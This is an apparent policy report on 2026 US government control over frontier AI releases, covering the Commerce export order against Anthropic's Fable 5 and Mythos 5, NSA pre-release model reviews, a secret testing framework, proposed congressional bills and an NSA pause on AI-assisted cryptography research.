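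The government would probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. If foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access gives away some of the technology. Anthropic has weakened its own position by repeatedly warning that Chinese developers do this to Claude. The Harvard Law Review essay answers this argument by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Skilled engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the finished program as a deemed export. The analogy is a good legal argument, but it leaves open whether distillation has become so cheap that regulators should treat it differently.

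Officials could instead argue that the order controlled the models' answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks it is arguable that a model's instructions for a cyberattack qualify. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. It also covered harmless requests from foreign customers, such as asking for a recipe.

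#### Scope and procedure

The order's scope raises a separate problem. Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a short list of countries, but he barred Canadians, Britons and everyone else too. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports some risk of foreign military-intelligence use, given the models' reported cyber capabilities, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. The government's best reply is that a company that can't tell its users apart can't keep out only the dangerous ones. A court would then have to decide whether Fable's safeguards were too weak to rely on, the factual question on which the two sides disagreed.

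Four House members, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) whether the Commerce Department had carried out the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Commerce would presumably say that Congress allowed interim controls for urgent cases. That defense is plausible for a requirement lasting a few weeks, but less so for one that runs "until further notice".

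Not all of Anthropic's possible defences were strong either. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and Fable had been open to the public for three days, but people could only use it, not copy it. Lawyers may plead both this exemption and the claim that customers receive only a service, but a judge would notice the conflict, because it is hard to say that Anthropic had distributed software its customers never got.

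Other laws might not have worked much better for the government. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, under a statute that lets presidents restrict dealings with foreigners in an emergency. But that statute protects "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

On these arguments, an order limited to weights would probably have survived in court, but the bar on ordinary customers would have been hard to defend. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose developers include Canadians working in Canada, sued on 23 June, saying the shutdown threatened its existence. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on the order. Anthropic did not join the suit and publicly thanked the administration for its partnership. The department's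 reading of its power therefore remains untested in court, and it could send the same letter again.

### Security measure or political leverage

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the fullest version of the security explanation. By his account, a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the flaw, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable, and the company refused. He described the order as a reluctant last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order disproportionate.

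An earlier episode supports Sacks. Officials had also considered export controls when they became worried about a South Korean telecommunications company to which Anthropic had given Mythos. They held off when Anthropic revoked the company's access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). If the administration had been looking for an excuse to hurt Anthropic, it could have used that one. The later controls also came off in stages as talks progressed, as one would expect if officials wanted to solve a problem. And Anthropic had itself said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so it should not have been surprised that officials agreed.

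The other reading connects the order to the Pentagon dispute, which was still in the courts. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof he had been right to throw Anthropic out. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal campaign against one company or extreme hawkishness (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Ball also found it strange that a government willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would bar Britons from using an American model.

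Two claims from Anthropic's side count against the security explanation. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results as Fable had in the Amazon report, yet the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved it before its release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and the administration published no technical evidence in reply. However, OpenAI also came under pressure that month and restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

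The security concern was probably genuine, and Anthropic's bad relations with the administration probably made a harsh response more likely. It isn't publicly known how much each contributed. The result matters more than the motive for the balance between companies and governments. The order gave the government leverage, whether or not anyone intended it to, and Anthropic ended up making commitments about future models that went well beyond repairing one safeguard. Hegseth's threats in February had not changed the company's position. This time the government acted first and negotiated afterwards, while Anthropic's newest product was off the market and the company was preparing to go public.

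Anthropic also had less reason to resist on principle. In an essay that same month, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found it unacceptably risky. But he also wanted safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism, and the letter contained none.

The leverage also carried risks for the government. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the precedent could spread far beyond Anthropic and teach foreign customers not to build on American AI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called Washington's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance. Rozenshtein expected officials to want a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry. A government that wants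 its companies to dominate the world market can switch off their best products only briefly or rarely without damaging that aim.

### Control over weights and release: level 2

This episode raises the score for control over weights and release from 1 to 2. The diffusion rule had justified only a 1, because the government withdrew the rule before anyone had to obey it. In June, the government actually used its power. A frontier model disappeared from the market worldwide within hours of one letter, and it came back only when the commerce secretary agreed.

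Lutnick's reserved right to reimpose the controls is a threat against one company rather than a standing rule, because there is no published test that another developer could apply to its own models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Approving models is what a licensing office would do, although the president's executive order ten days before the June letter had disclaimed mandatory licensing. The score would rise to 3 if BIS made such approval a regular requirement. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could do this by publishing technical thresholds for worrying models in a holding category of the control list, so that every developer above them would know it needed a licence.

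Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a wider shift in this kind of regulation, from controlling items like weights and chips to controlling who may use a model and for what. That shift leaves much of the work to companies, which have to watch their users and judge their intentions. The June order fits that description, since only Anthropic could carry it out or repair the safeguard. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, checked the old and new safeguards, but Anthropic trained the new one.

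Capability stays at level 1 because the order gave the government no means of running or building a model itself. If the talks had failed, the public would have lost Fable and the government would have had no replacement.

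## Government testing of models before release

Ten days before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, President Trump signed an executive order under which companies would voluntarily show the government their most capable models before release, without needing a licence. Before the end of the month, OpenAI had limited a launch at the government's request. By December, Axios was reporting that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

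### What the executive order provides

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models" but doesn't define them. It directs officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. The director of the NSA then decides which models are above it, after consulting the national cyber director (the White House's lead cybersecurity official) and others. Only cyber abilities count, so a model whose only worrying ability was helping someone design a pathogen would not be covered. Because the test is classified, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model qualifies.

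A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order sets no timetable for the general release that follows and does not specify what happens if the testers find something alarming.

Clause 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than it seems, because it limits only what officials may do under that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' authority under other laws. Commerce could therefore use export law against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's text, though doing so may have violated its spirit.

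### From Commerce's testers to the NSA

Voluntary testing began in 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results and did not include every frontier developer.

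The second gap narrowed in May 2026, when many of the other leading developers agreed to testing, according to the James Madison Institute. The Cairo Review names Google, Microsoft and xAI, and adds that the Commerce Department took down its web page about the new agreements shortly after posting it. Officials were then arguing over how to respond to Mythos, and some wanted much more than voluntary tests. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security.

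The White House planned to sign an order in late May that would have given the government 90 days to review each model. It cancelled the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Critics of the draft mostly objected that it would slow American companies in their race with China, but some also feared that voluntary review would become a licensing requirement, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days for review. The industry had won a shorter review period, but this mattered less than what officials did outside the order.

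Lawfare also noted that the order moved the work from the civilian standards office to the security establishment. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had to design the framework. Commerce was only consulted, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

Involving the NSA makes practical sense because it has far more people who understand offensive hacking than any standards body. But the agency is also a customer. It was reportedly already using Mythos, and three days after the order, Trump told the security agencies in a memorandum to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The NSA may therefore want to use models it considers too dangerous for others. The order calls for limits on what the government does with a model it receives for testing, but leaves the details to a framework that is not public.

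### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

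The delay lasted only 12 days, but the government had intervened at a stage the order does not cover, between release to partners and release to the public, and more than a month before the framework was finished. OpenAI complied with the request but objected to making government vetting of early users the normal way to launch a model, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. He told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that officials had not hired the necessary experts and were now deciding approvals by an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

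### A seven-page framework that nobody may read

The administration finished the framework around the start of August and decided to show it only to companies taking part in the process. Officials went through it with industry representatives on 4 August, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Most open-source developers were not shown it, so Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the big companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

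Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government sent an index listing 30 records totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page.

Even the index is informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes its contents:

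- a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, that name the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The 28 messages date from 25 June to 17 September, an average of more than two a week. The first went out the day before OpenAI's limited launch. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the national cyber director's office. Companies therefore seem to send in lists of customers, and officials seem to reply with the names they have cleared. The index doesn't show whether officials ever removed a name, which would be the best test of how much power they have over the lists.

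When asked for records of the framework's legal authority, the government pointed to the May draft, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If there are no other records, the framework probably has no statute of its own. It would need one unless participation is truly voluntary.

The government justifies the secrecy mainly by saying that disclosure could gravely damage national security. This is plausible for a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool, but less so for every line of a document explaining how companies can volunteer. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question.

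### The reported NSA reviews

On 6 December Axios reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", according to the article, which interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Axios compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and said it was unclear why officials had kept it quiet.

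If the Axios report is right, it is the most important evidence in this section, but it names no model, developer or date, gives no legal basis, and quotes no official on the reviews. The "several" models might include the three already known from June (Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6). "Pulled back" describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 well, but "rejected" doesn't fit any of the three very well, since it suggests that a company showed officials a model, was refused, and kept it in-house. Axios attributes the scrutiny to the NSA but the rejections to the administration, so it isn't clear that the NSA itself can refuse a model.

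Companies might have readily agreed to some of these rejections. A developer that learns from the NSA that its model can break into a widely used system may want to fix the model before anyone else finds out. A rejection the developer would have welcomed is little evidence of who has power over release.

### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system for AI models. He makes his fullest argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which the think tank published in August. He argues that no single step created the system but that the steps together did, because the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. His October article for Lawfare, *The Many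 Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which also uses the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system" in its title, asks, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share them with foreign governments.

People with quite different politics agree that government testing has become a form of licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author predicted, when Trump signed the order, that it would really set up an involuntary approval system, and it cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing because officials act arbitrarily and after the fact.

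#### What a company risks by refusing

The order contains no penalty for companies that decline to take part. However, a law firm's note on Mondaq, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, warns that they could face national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations, and concludes that taking part may be nearly mandatory in practice.

The larger risk is an export letter like the one Anthropic received. Even a developer that thinks it would win in court has to get through the weeks before a judge acts, when its competitors are on the market and it is not. Any company that sells to defence contractors also risks being treated the way the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

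#### Whether any company has refused

No developer is publicly known to have refused a review under the framework. Anthropic came closest. By Sacks's account, it refused to fix or withdraw Fable, and the export order followed. But Fable was already on the market, and the framework did not yet exist. People outside the process also don't know which companies belong to it, so a refusal could have gone unnoticed.

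Cooperation alone is weak evidence of coercion. Anthropic and OpenAI had let NIST test their models since 2024, long before any company had suffered for refusing, and they get free expert testing and some political cover from it. The GPT-5.6 delay is better evidence, because OpenAI plainly did not want it and accepted it two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, though Conner concedes that OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily.

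#### What would show the claim wrong

The clearest counterexample would be a leading developer releasing a covered model without review, or over officials' objections, and facing no consequences. The claim would also look weak if the government published the framework and it only let officials advise, leaving companies free to release after 30 days even if officials object. A ruling that export law does not cover hosted models would remove the strongest penalty, though it would not change what happened in June.

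The word "licensing" is partly misleading, because an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. Here the criteria are secret and nobody has described an appeal process. Ordinary licensing rules also apply to everyone in the trade, whereas this framework may not cover open-weight models at all. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), Protect Democracy's page on its lawsuit, describes the framework as applying to models whose code the developers keep private.

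Conner's description still fits the evidence better than "voluntary" for the largest American developers of closed models. All the known interventions support it, and no company is known to have tested what the government would do if it refused. But the argument depends heavily on events from two weeks in June and one anonymous report in December.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to the Washington Examiner. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Axios wrote that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice, and that the NSA is the only agency with the skills and staff to test top models.

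The force's powers are unclear. A director of national intelligence coordinates spy agencies and has no general power to license private products, so Clayton would presumably have to rely on the NSA's tests, Commerce's export powers or the companies' goodwill. In a statement on 5 December, Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential". The appointment suggests that pre-release review is moving further into the intelligence agencies, where outsiders will learn less about it. It does not add to the government's power over releases until the force delays or approves one.

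### What Congress might add

None of the main proposals in Congress had become law by 4 December. Three of them would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of the three would override stronger state laws. The fourth proposal in the table is Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, which The Cairo Review quotes.

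| Proposal | Power over release | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Can block a dangerous model | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Must approve an advanced model before release | Makes approval the normal condition for release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Can block a dangerous model | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms, and can limit how fast capabilities grow |
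| Blackburn draft | Not reported | Mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence |

The FRONTIER Act would change the least in practice, because the administration already seems able to stop a model it considers dangerous. The act would give that power a legal basis and put it under civilian control. The MONITOR Act goes further by requiring companies to wait for approval before releasing a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let them release it unless officials intervene. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore delay releases much more under the MONITOR Act.

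The SAFE AI Act would cover the development of models as well as their release. Evaluators inside a company could see a model months before anyone proposed to sell it, and a limit on the growth of capabilities would let officials influence what the company trains next. Of the proposals in the table, this one comes closest to directing a private research programme. However, it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

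Blackburn's draft is the only one of the four reported to raise state ownership, and it does so only alongside unspecified alternatives.

All four proposals are at level 1 on this report's scale. If Congress passed any of the first three, some of the government's current power would probably move from the White House and the NSA to an agency that has to follow a statute. The government as a whole might gain power while the president lost some freedom to use it case by case.

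### Formal rules or less control

OpenAI published its own plan on the day Trump signed the order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules, and that voluntary commitments are no longer enough. It calls on Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it money, classified computing facilities and the freedom to hire quickly. Once CAISI is ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release.

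But under this plan, CAISI would only test the model and recommend changes, with no power to approve or block its release. The developer would decide what to do and publish the findings with its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty, so GPT-5.6 would probably have launched on schedule.

The plan suits OpenAI well because it would also replace state laws on the same risks with one federal law. It does not address the hardest case, a company that releases a model despite an alarming evaluation. Dario Amodei's proposal that same month is stronger on that point because it would let the government block a model after an outside assessment. OpenAI would presumably reply that public findings and legal liability deter recklessness, but that is less reassuring for a model that could do its damage in a week.

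Conner worries more about abuse. He writes that under secret rules, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leave out its Democratic counterpart shortly before an election. He proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. The James Madison Institute fears similar abuse but opposes coercive powers, arguing that CAISI's voluntary tests are already enough and that such powers would let officials block models until they got political concessions.

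Adam Thierer argues more broadly against government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published four days before the order against Anthropic. He distinguishes "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) from "soft" forms such as government shareholdings, and argues that both assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work, and expects officials who co-own AI systems to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop.

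Thierer mainly attacks ownership, but the argument also applies to release. An official who chooses which customers may have a new model first also chooses, to some extent, who can discover its uses. Foreign competition makes such control more harmful. Stratfor warns that American limits on release could help Chinese rivals sell competing models, and The Cairo Review predicts that they will make Chinese open-source models in particular more attractive.

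These are good arguments against the MONITOR Act, which could let a cautious regulator hold up the whole industry. They are weaker against published rules in general, because Thierer himself accepts "generally applicable regulations" as a sensible alternative to state ownership. When Congress passed no law, the administration intervened company by company. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* attributes this pattern to an administration that had promised to leave AI alone. Someone who dislikes political interference in markets should probably prefer a narrow law that a company can read and challenge in court to what happened in June.

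### Control over release: level 3, narrowly

The score for control over release rises from 2 to 3 because the government now appears to have a regular practice, which qualifies for a 3 just as a formal rule would. It has a written framework and a classified test, it cleared early users in more than two messages a week over the summer, and it has reportedly turned down several models. A developer that resists may face action like the export order.

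The grade would go back to 2 if the models in Axios's report turned out to be the ones already known from June and companies could ignore the framework without penalty. The grade applies to closed models from large American developers, since open-weight releases may be outside the system. A 4 would require an agency to have lasting custody of a leading model's weights, and no public evidence suggests that testing has led to this.

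## The NSA's pause on cryptography research and its plan for security clearances

In autumn 2026 the NSA reportedly asked three companies to stop using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. This was an earlier intervention than testing a model before release, which leaves its developer free to choose what to research. By December the NSA was considering a rule that only people with a security clearance could do this encryption research.

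### What a security clearance is

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information up to a certain level. The main American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and the most sensitive intelligence work needs further approval. An agency or a contractor with classified work has to sponsor the person, who fills in a long questionnaire about relatives abroad, foreign travel, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Government investigators check the answers, and an agency then decides. A Secret clearance often takes a few months, and a Top Secret clearance can take a year or more. The employer needs a clearance too, and Anthropic's took 18 months.

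Someone who is refused a clearance has little recourse. The Supreme Court held in 1988, in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, that nobody has a right to one, and courts have mostly declined to review refusals since. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens qualify. People cleared for the most sensitive intelligence promise to submit related writing for review before they publish it, even after they change jobs.

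These conditions are reasonable for the government's own secrets, since it can choose whom to tell. But when a company makes discoveries with its own staff and money, a mathematician would need official permission to do the research at all, and long waits for clearances would work like a ban.

### Clearances at AI companies before the autumn

Until then, as far as is publicly known, AI companies had used clearances only for government work, such as supplying Claude Gov. The engineers Anthropic placed inside the NSA presumably held clearances too. Companies did their own vetting of the people who built commercial models.

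Outsiders had proposed going much further in 2024, when Aschenbrenner and *Soft Nationalization* both discussed government vetting of researchers for frontier AI development in general, not just one branch of mathematics. The closest the government had come was the June export order, which briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from two models. It restricted access by nationality and required no background checks.

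### How the research stopped

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing AI-assisted code-breaking research. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted the next day, the cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed the timing, because the world was in the middle of replacing its old encryption with post-quantum algorithms and it was a good moment to find out which of the new ones were weak.

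The later findings were more sensitive because they concerned cryptography already in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article, traces the matter to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

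The NSA then asked for a pause and wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), which recounts the New York Times's reporting. In a Reuters report of 6 December, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), sources say that Anthropic's research has been on hold since October, that Google's effectively stopped in November, and that OpenAI has also paused its work.

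All of this comes from anonymous sources, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. The pause may also not cover all cryptography research. On 30 November, well into its reported pause, Anthropic published new results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the main post-quantum standards. The company may have finished that work before the pause, or the NSA may have objected only to research on older systems.

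On 2 December the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency and the national cyber director's office said in a joint statement that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the NSA did not identify the affected systems, but eight large technology companies publicly supported a faster move.

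Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly reported them to the government. The findings did not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

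The statement does not mention a pause, but it cites with approval an argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This looks like a polite objection to the NSA's request, since the rest of the statement stresses how closely the companies worked with officials.

Officials could intervene because the companies that had made the discoveries told them. VandeHei writes that the news "spooked" the NSA, which suggests at least that the speed of progress surprised the agency.

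### What the NSA is considering

Reuters reported that the NSA had shared three proposed rules with AI companies. The right-hand column of this table lists the closest existing equivalent to each.

| Proposal | What the NSA would gain | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry | A say over who does the research | Clearances for contractors on government projects |
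| A first look at significant findings | Early knowledge of each weakness | The companies' own reports to the government in 2026 |
| Limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses | Fewer outsiders making the same discoveries | Safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding |

The second and third proposals would mostly make mandatory what Anthropic and OpenAI already do. The clearance proposal would be a bigger change. Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, according to Reuters.

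The first and third proposals also depend on each other. In a conventional secret programme, most of the knowledge is in people's heads and files, so vetting the people protects it. Here, a general-purpose model did much of the discovery work. If the same model goes on sale without safeguards, an uncleared customer might rediscover what a cleared researcher has to keep secret. The NSA therefore can't rely on clearances alone, and a serious attempt to contain the research would also involve controlling how companies release their models.

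#### Whether the rules would be binding

Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intended formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. "Sensitive cryptography work" could cover only a few dozen specialists at three companies, or it could also include university mathematicians who use a commercial model or engineers who run routine tests of a new model's abilities.

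The legal basis is just as uncertain. The executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, which normally excludes a company's independent research. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which the Atomic Energy Act treats as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but Congress has passed no similar law for cryptography.

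The small team that the NSA reportedly asked for could change this. If its members worked under a government contract, or built on information from the agency, officials would have a much stronger claim to control the results and could classify them. Existing rules would then require everyone on the team to have a clearance.

Export law is the other obvious route, and the Commerce Department has traditionally guarded against the spread of American cryptography. Its control list already covers products designed for code-breaking and the technology for developing them. The regulations exempt fundamental research, meaning work that researchers ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A company that agrees to keep its findings secret at the NSA's request may therefore weaken its claim to the exemption.

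The government may not need either law, because developers may be wary of refusing an NSA request after the June export order. The companies may also have agreed willingly, since none would want to be the source of an attack on the world's banks. The reporting does not show which motive mattered more. Reuters's sources describe frustrated researchers, but those researchers may not have made the decision.

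### What would happen to foreign staff

A hypothetical company has twelve cryptographers. Six are US citizens, two are foreigners with permanent residence, and four are foreigners who work in California on temporary visas or in a London office.

Under an export order like the one in June, the company would need licences only for the last four, because the rule on deemed exports treats permanent residents like citizens. A clearance requirement would exclude the two permanent residents as well. The six citizens would also have to stop work unless they already held clearances, and they might wait many months for a decision. The company could transfer people already cleared to support the Pentagon, but those people, such as engineers who install Claude on military networks, aren't necessarily mathematicians.

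Some of the excluded researchers might have made the original discoveries. One of Reuters's sources said that officials may classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and bar them from seeing it. Those cryptographers would still remember how they did it. A researcher whom an American company can no longer employ on cryptography has a good reason to join a university or competitor abroad, which is the opposite of what the NSA wants.

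Exemptions could reduce the damage. The government can grant foreigners limited access to some classified material case by case, and in June the commerce secretary let Anthropic's foreign staff regain access to Mythos after two weeks. But a company that has to ask for each exemption depends on officials for its staffing, even if they usually grant the requests.

### Altman, Soghoian and Goldwasser

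In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". He also called encryption something of a special case, so his argument doesn't extend to other research, although officials could make similar claims about biology or autonomous weapons.

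Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the plan will fail because foreign AI companies will do the research that Americans cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that leading companies and other independent experts argue that controls on research would damage national security.

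Altman and Soghoian could both be right, since Altman was talking about who should decide and Soghoian about whether restrictions can work. Soghoian's point is strongest against a permanent monopoly, but the NSA might settle for a delay that gives banks, hospitals and armed forces time to replace weak encryption.

However, a delay may not last long enough. Reuters cites estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that also holds for code-breaking, a Chinese laboratory would reach the same results about three months after the Americans. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what the weaknesses are, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems earlier. Most organisations will take longer. Secrecy could still help by preventing a theft that would eliminate the three-month lead.

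The same 90-day estimate is the basis for a complaint that the pause is using up the American lead. One of Reuters's sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, about two-thirds of the 90 days. That comparison probably exaggerates the loss, because the 90 days refer to the general ability of models, and nobody has reported a pause in training them. When Anthropic's cryptographers resume, they may have a stronger model than the one they used in October.

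The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the field's foundations, accepts part of the government's case. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use and welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. But she distinguishes caution about publishing from slowing the research itself. People trust an algorithm because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research leaves everyone less sure that the algorithms they use are secure. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few companies. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers without such an interest commonly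 make the same argument.

Her distinction fits two of the NSA's proposals fairly well. A first look at new findings and limits on what anonymous customers can do are both forms of careful disclosure. Clearances would slow the research and keep many of the best people out of it.

The case for continuing is also stronger for new encryption algorithms than for older ones. Defenders already know they need to replace older encryption, so another attack on it would mainly add urgency. Finding a flaw in one of the new algorithms would be much more valuable now, before the whole internet depends on it. If the NSA's pause covers both kinds of research, it stops the more useful work on new algorithms as well as the more dangerous work on older ones.

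It is also unclear what the NSA would do with its first look. The agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and an unreported weakness helps it break in. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Soghoian as saying, "You never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots." This time the agency chose to protect systems, and issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. But the companies already knew about the weaknesses and could have pressed for a warning themselves. Under the proposed rules, fewer people outside the agency could do that.

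### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Reuters describes the clearance plan as potentially the most stringent American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and failed. American law then treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could easily export only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all.

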